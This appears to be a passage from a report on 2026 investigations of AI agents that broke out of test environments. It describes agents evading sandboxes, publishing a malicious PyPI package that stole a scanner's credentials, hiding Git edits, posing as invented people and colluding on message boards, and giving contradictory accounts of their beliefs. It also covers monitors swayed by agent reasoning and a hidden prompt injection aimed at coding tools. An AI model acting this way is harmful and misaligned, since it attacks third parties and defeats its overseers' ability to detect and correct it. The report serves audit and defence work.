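These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't make the most important findings stand out. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but a message or line of reasoning could be hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to rely substantially on the analysts' judgement. They discovered some of the analysts' errors only after some time, and they expect that others remain.

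Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This weakens their finding that the agents were trying to fool only an automated scorer, because that finding depends on the agents' own explanations and on which of those explanations Sol showed to people.

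The analysts may even have lied. Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

A model from another company could have reread some of the transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read the reasoning of its unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

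Anthropic tested hiding an agent's reasoning from an AI monitor so that the agent's explanations would not sway it. The company ran an existing monitor on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, commands and results.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss an attack. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the monitor flagged the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing, and nothing in the commands or results triggered the monitor. An auditor would do better to have one reader review the transcripts with the reasoning and another without it, then look closely at the transcripts on which they disagree.

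### Searching for incidents nobody had noticed

Wijk and colleagues knew an attack had happened. Anthropic and AISI also had to find out whether their agents had done anything similar that nobody had noticed.

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | Search by AI agents | Three incidents |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million | Scan for signs of internet access, then Claude read 9.2 million | The three incidents and a fourth already found in August |
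| AISI, July runs | 122 | Automated scan and expert reading | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |
| AISI, older tests | About 40,000 | Scan for similar behaviour | Not reported by iTnews |

In its first search, Anthropic identified three incidents within a day of starting, and disclosed them less than a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the search covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, and it missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

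Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, but the fourth, found in the missing set, took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months.

For the wider search, Anthropic no longer guessed which tests had internet access. It included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which runs its hacking tests, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs such as public web addresses and passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude to read.

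The remaining transcripts, about 98% of the total or 472 million, got only the first check. The search could have missed an agent that reached the internet without leaving one of those signs. It also wasn't designed to find misconduct that happened entirely offline. For example, hiding an edit from a Git history, as the early version of Mythos Preview did, need not involve a public web address. The result is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models had not attacked many other outsiders, but much weaker evidence about concealment in general.

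Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would show whether the first stage often missed incidents, but it couldn't rule out rare misses. If people carefully read 1,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the discarded transcripts contained one. But 0.3% of 472 million is about 1.4 million, so many incidents could still be undetected.

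AISI had only 122 runs, so it could review all of them. It could also compare the myNetwork transcript with the accounts and posts the agent had left on GitHub, which existed independently of AISI's logs. The review is therefore strong evidence of what those agents tried to do. It is less complete evidence of the effects, because a transcript may show that an agent sent a file without showing whether anyone opened it.

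AISI then scanned transcripts from its older tests. According to iTnews, it had covered about 40,000 transcripts, containing close to four million messages, by the time of the August report. The older transcripts averaged about 100 messages each, compared with about 1,700 in the July runs, so the agents in them had generally done much less. A short test gives an agent little opportunity to invent several people and keep up an argument between them. Finding nothing in these transcripts would therefore be weak evidence about how newer agents behave when they work for more than a day.

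### Testing what an agent said it believed

Investigators who find an incident may still misjudge it if they accept the agent's account of what it was thinking. Anthropic made this mistake in July, when it accepted its models' statements that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

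By September Anthropic had changed its view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of their actions. But it was concerned that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and it had some reason to doubt that Mythos 5's reasoning was entirely genuine.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. Researchers showed each command result from the original run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It could evidently recognise the signs, but during the attack it explained most of them away or didn't discuss them.

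The researchers also paused the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged that possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. In those cases, at least one of the two contradictory answers was not an honest report of its beliefs.

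Those answers are still hard to interpret. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the response, and a model may not know why it acted as it did. An investigator who asks only one question could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a denial or a confession.

Investigators can rerun the model from a point in the transcript, which avoids relying on its answers and shows whether the original run was typical. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued attacking, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

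Reruns have the same weaknesses as the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI, including invented replies and misconduct carried over from before the restart. Investigators also need access to the model to rerun it. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. They could study what the agents had written, but they couldn't test how the agents would have behaved with different information.

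AI models also classified most of the results of Anthropic's experiments, and people could not check every classification. Anthropic trusts comparisons made with the same classifier more than any single percentage. If a classifier is slightly too lenient, for example, the 13% and the 27% could both be too low while the difference between them is still real. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyze it themselves.

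### Who chose the evidence?

OpenAI had a lot of control over the Hugging Face investigation. It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with Wijk and colleagues. One was whether the agents had actively concealed what they did. OpenAI asked to add another, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated it. The dates also limited the outside investigation. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that their intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, but the outside investigators examined neither the message boards nor the later intrusion.

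OpenAI also chose the transcripts. It first supplied about 285, which it said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that misses agents that used the message board but took no obvious part in the attack. The investigators had planned to spend two days on the work, but they returned twice to deal with gaps in the data. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by contact with the board, and they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

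The investigators' sample of 100 messages also helped check whether OpenAI had given them a badly incomplete set of transcripts. If the company had withheld the transcripts of many agents that posted on the board, the investigators would have found messages that no agent in their set had written. However, OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI, state that apart from the redactions they note in the text, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check the redacted material, but three people from outside OpenAI saw the unredacted transcripts.

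Anthropic and AISI wrote the main accounts of their own incidents, then asked METR for outside reviews. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. In August, AISI was still settling the scope of METR's review of the July runs, and by October it was sharing the transcripts.

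METR's involvement helped even before its review of Anthropic's incidents began. Anthropic discovered the missing set of transcripts while collecting material for METR, and having to hand over evidence gives a company a reason to check that it is complete.

### What changed in October and November

In October, Anthropic gave METR much broader access than OpenAI had given outside investigators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

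Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language article on the agreement (2026) reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This could make concealment much easier to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for each set of data, so they had to know what to ask for. Someone who can search the company's systems might find transcripts that the company overlooked.

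Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of information. According to Syzov, these include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Even when investigators have extensive access, the public may see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say how much they relied on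 redacted evidence.

That report was not about a cover-up, but similar redactions would be a serious problem in an investigation of one. Judging whether an agent was hiding something often depends on the exact order of its actions or the wording of one message. If a company removes those details, readers have to trust the investigator's description of them, though that is still better than having only the company's description.

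OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as outside assessors METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Each agreement covers specific questions.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

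The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they had less access than OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees.

Apollo Research had argued for that level of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), less than two months before it announced the pilot. It reasoned that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The pilot solves part of this problem by letting Apollo Research study models during training, though with agreed limits on what its staff can see. OpenAI has allowed them to explain those limits publicly, so readers should be able to tell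 whether a finding of no concealment covers the places where an agent was most likely to hide something.

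## What does code review not reach, and what covers the gap?

The maintainer of myNetwork could stop an attack by refusing to merge it. In other incidents disclosed that summer, agents reached real computers without a merge. Mythos 5 published malware directly to a public software registry during one of Anthropic's tests, and in another of AISI's July runs it got code to run on GitHub's machines. The myNetwork agent also left instructions where other people's coding tools might read them. More careful review would have made no difference in these cases because none of these actions needed a maintainer's approval.

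### Malware published without a review

People install most Python software from PyPI, a public registry where anyone with an account can publish a package without a required review. Mythos 5 used PyPI in one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model found that the company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it. Because the company was fictional, only people outside the exercise could install the package.

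To publish the package, the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, then tried to pay for one using any online payment credentials and cryptocurrency it could find. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's sign-up checks delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from these obstacles that this was no longer just an exercise.

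The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically. This kept the exposure short, but it happened only after the package had been published and had run on other people's systems.

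The package hid its purpose from anyone who installed it, but Anthropic found that the model didn't conceal its actions afterwards, so an auditor looking only for altered logs or false reports could have missed one of the most harmful runs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents did not detect the activity themselves.

### Code that ran in GitHub's containers

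In a separate AISI run, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and four organisations, according to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a blog post by the company Chaos Labs. The agent put malicious package information in some of the repositories, and it was processed by Dependabot, a GitHub service that looks for updates to the outside software a project uses. The agent's code then ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers, which are isolated environments for running software.

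GitHub holds automated jobs from first-time contributors to protect a project's maintainer from strangers, but here the agent owned the repositories, so it didn't need a maintainer's approval.

GitHub built the containers to run untrusted code, as Chaos Labs points out, and AISI found no sign that the agent escaped them or compromised the systems underneath. The agent's code ran in more places than the PyPI package did, but it caused no known harm. The container where Demir tested the code held nothing for the agent to steal, whereas the security company's scanner, which also ran untrusted code, had credentials for a real database.

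### Instructions for other people's coding tools

The myNetwork agent's crash report on myPhotos contained an instruction that a person reading the page could not see, but coding agents often fetch the text behind the page, which included it. Gooding reports that the instruction was for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three widely used coding agents, to download and run a script.

If the maintainer had asked one of these tools to investigate the crash, the tool might have run the script on the maintainer's computer before proposing any change, and then written a good fix. A reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in the diff, because the harm would have happened while the tool was reading the bug report. Outside attackers can also plant text like this to make a coding agent act against the people who review its work.

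According to GitHub's documentation, GitHub removes hidden text from issues and comments before passing them to its coding agent, Copilot. This safeguard is partial, because an attacker can also put an instruction in plain view, and a tool that fetches the text another way may not have the same filter. Running the tool without access to valuable credentials, and requiring it to ask before executing anything it found in an issue, is more dependable.

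### Protecting a project's code and history

The table lists published safeguards, the gap each one covers and what it leaves open.

| Gap | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites shared history | Branch protection | Branches outside the project, and people or agents who can change the settings |
| A commit carries a false name | Signed commits | Agents that hold a valid key |
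| The only approver is the person who used the agent | A second approver | Projects with one maintainer |
| A release differs from the reviewed code | Build provenance | Malicious code in the source itself |
| An agent alters the record of its run | Logs the agent cannot edit | Entries that were false from the start |
| An agent attacks outside systems | Restricted network access | Misconfigured or flawed restrictions |
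| An agent publishes without a merge | Approval before release | Accounts the agent opens for itself |

Branch protection works best against an agent inside a company. A project can apply the rules to administrators too, but the agent must not be able to change them. One project in Transluce's study had the right safeguard, a review requirement, but it had also given its agent permission to remove that requirement, and the agent did.

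The protection would not have stopped the myNetwork agent from rewriting its history, because the agent did so on its own branch. But GitHub does show in a pull request's timeline when someone has replaced the branch's history, and it marks edited comments. A maintainer who noticed several of these signs shortly after a public accusation would have had good reason to stop trusting the thread.

Projects can also require signed commits. Signing wouldn't have exposed miraholt31, since a new account can have a valid key. It is more useful when a company gives each agent its own key, because if the company later catches an agent hiding a change, it can find everything else that agent signed. Lowenstein Sandler recommends tying each machine identity to one system, one purpose, one owner and a fixed period. Otherwise, an investigator may know which account acted but not which agent was using it.

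GitHub can require that someone other than the person who pushed the latest version approves it. Similarly, where a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for a change doesn't count. The Copilot rule addresses the problem that an agent's only human reviewer is often its own user. However, the experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that a second approver who isn't looking for security problems may add little, and a volunteer who runs a project alone has nobody else to ask.

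Build provenance, a record of which source code went into a release and which system built it, covers the step between review and release. It is the main idea of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software from tampering. At SLSA's first build level, the producer only has to supply this record. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service must also resist tampering by its users.

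The xz attack shows why it can help to have a trusted service build releases from the public repository. The attacker left a key part of the backdoor out of the repository and put it only in the release files, so someone who reviewed the repository would not have seen it. If users had accepted only releases built by such a service, the attacker would have had to put that part where other developers could read it, though they might still have missed it.

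Provenance would have helped much less with the PyPI package, because a malicious release built from malicious source code can still have an accurate provenance record. The SLSA specification treats a producer who deliberately makes harmful software as a separate threat, which controls on writing and reviewing code probably cannot fix. A developer who accepted packages only from producers they already trusted would have been safe, but the security company's scanner had to install unknown packages to check them.

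### Logs, credentials and permission to publish

Investigators can work around a rewritten history or an edited comment if a separate log exists. Lowenstein Sandler notes that investigators normally treat logs and repository histories as traces of the conduct they are studying, but an agent can also help create and modify those traces. It suggests asking whether an agent needs permission to write to a system that may later serve as evidence. If the agent does, the company should keep an independent log that nobody can change.

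Separate logs seem to have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, which found no successful deletion from the authoritative record. But a log that nobody can edit will still preserve false entries, like the ones the agents in that case created. The logging system should therefore record commands and results where they happen instead of relying on what the agent's environment reports.

A log review also depends on what the log includes. For its July runs, AISI initially had only summaries of the models' reasoning, supplied by their developers, and it cautioned that such summaries may be less faithful than the original reasoning.

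Lowenstein Sandler proposes that a company pick one important agent workflow and try to reconstruct it from records alone. The company should be able to tell what instructions the agent received, which credentials it used, whom it contacted, which actions needed approval and which records would still exist after 90 days. Even 90 days may be too short, since nobody noticed the January break-in during Anthropic's tests for about seven months. Keeping full logs longer costs money and means storing more private material, which is another reason to protect the logs carefully.

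Credentials also need limits. If the GitHub token that one Mythos 5 agent left in public had expired when that agent's run ended, agents in later runs could not have used it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also recommends that organisations limit agents' permissions and test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

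A company can also let an agent prepare a release but require a person to publish it. GitHub supports this by holding a deployment until a named person approves it. The hold must stop the agent. In AISI's tests, automatic replies often failed to stop GPT-6 Astra, which took them as permission.

An approval rule on any company's official account would not have applied to Mythos 5's PyPI package, because the model published it from an account it had just created. To stop the upload, Anthropic would have had to block the connection to PyPI or catch the attempt as it happened.

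Approvals also take time. If a developer starts 20 agent sessions a day and each asks for permission five times, answering at 30 seconds a request would take 50 minutes a day. People may start approving requests without reading them, as Yu and colleagues suspect has happened with pull requests. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, merging to a live product or contacting a stranger.

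### What AISI and Anthropic changed

After the July incident, AISI promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that could flag or block actions during a test, and safer test designs. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it worked on these changes. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made all three changes by 1 October and was resuming most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped. AISI described this as the first phase of the work.

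AISI said in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had deliberately exempted these tests. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks should prevent a repeat of the faulty prompt.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added the classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time and moved its high-risk hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments. It also searched transcripts of recent internal tests for escapes. It found none from its own sandbox tooling, but it found that models had used misconfigurations, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems.

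Anthropic now asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use test environments with no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model itself look for a way out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one.

Testers also need to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone misconfigures the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a false statement of that kind helped Anthropic's models explain away signs that they were online. An instruction is harder for an agent to argue with, although it did not always work in the replays of the myNetwork run.

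Anthropic tested several of the new measures against its three main incidents. The new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model, would have blocked all three attacks, and the classifiers that guard Claude Code when it works without asking permission would have blocked two.

These results are encouraging, but they overstate how reliable the monitors are, because Anthropic built them after learning what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different. The cyber classifiers also don't cover the kind of test that caused the trouble, or approved customers' use of Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic was still developing rules for those customers.

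In April, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Although this was a large commitment even for a big company, it did not cover the outside evaluations where the break-ins happened.

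### How open-source projects treat AI contributions

Open-source projects have very different rules on AI-assisted contributions. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to allow them if a person takes responsibility and discloses significant AI use. The Linux kernel's guidance lets developers use AI assistants but requires a human, not an agent, to add the sign-off certifying the contributor's right to submit the code.

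The LLVM project, which makes widely used tools for building programming languages, adopted a policy in January 2026 that is more relevant to the problem at myNetwork. Contributors must read and understand AI-written code before asking anyone else to review it, and agents may not act in the project's public spaces without human approval. The policy is partly meant to spare volunteers from checking work that nobody else has read.

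These rules mainly help with contributors willing to follow them. A disclosure rule would not have identified miraholt31, who posed as a human, and an agent that invented Lena Brandt could presumably invent a sign-off too. But once someone has exposed the author, the rules give a maintainer a simple reason to reject the change without having to prove that the code is malicious.

A stronger option is to block pull requests from outsiders. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from existing collaborators. The restriction would have kept out the malicious pull request, but it also hurts projects that depend on newcomers. Demir was himself a newcomer, and he would have had less reason to look at myNetwork if it had closed its pull requests to outsiders.

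Most of the other safeguards also add work for volunteers, who have to set up the rules, manage keys and approve held jobs. Gooding worries that already stretched projects may struggle if agents repeat the same attack across many repositories. Settings that a platform turns on by default, such as the hold on first-time contributors' jobs, are more realistic for these projects than giving maintainers another task.

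### Restricting agents or reading what they write

Chaos Labs argues that an agent's scope must be limited by a technical boundary enforced across every tool, not by a prompt that the model interprets. The argument is strong because an agent's written reasoning can persuade a monitor, as Mythos 5's did, but a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the monitor believes. Anthropic thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied the agent's reasoning, also call it essential to build test environments in which a model could not cause harm even if it tried.

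Restrictions can fail too. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal store of software packages. They then spent about four and a half days in Hugging Face's systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Hugging Face was the first to detect and disclose the intrusion. Anthropic's environment failed because of a mistaken setting. In both cases, people believed the agents could not reach the internet, so they had less reason to watch for attacks on outside systems.

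Isolation also makes agents less useful, because many programming tasks require downloading packages or reading documentation. A company can limit agents to a short list of sites, but each site added gives an agent another possible way out. The package store at OpenAI was there so that the agents could do their work.

I would put restrictions first where an agent could do something irreversible, because a monitor that reads the transcript the next day can't undo the theft of credentials. Review is still necessary for whatever the restrictions allow. An agent can fix the recipe program without internet access, a publishing account or the user's passwords, but it still has to submit a diff and describe it. Network rules wouldn't stop it from changing the units and calling that a spelling fix.
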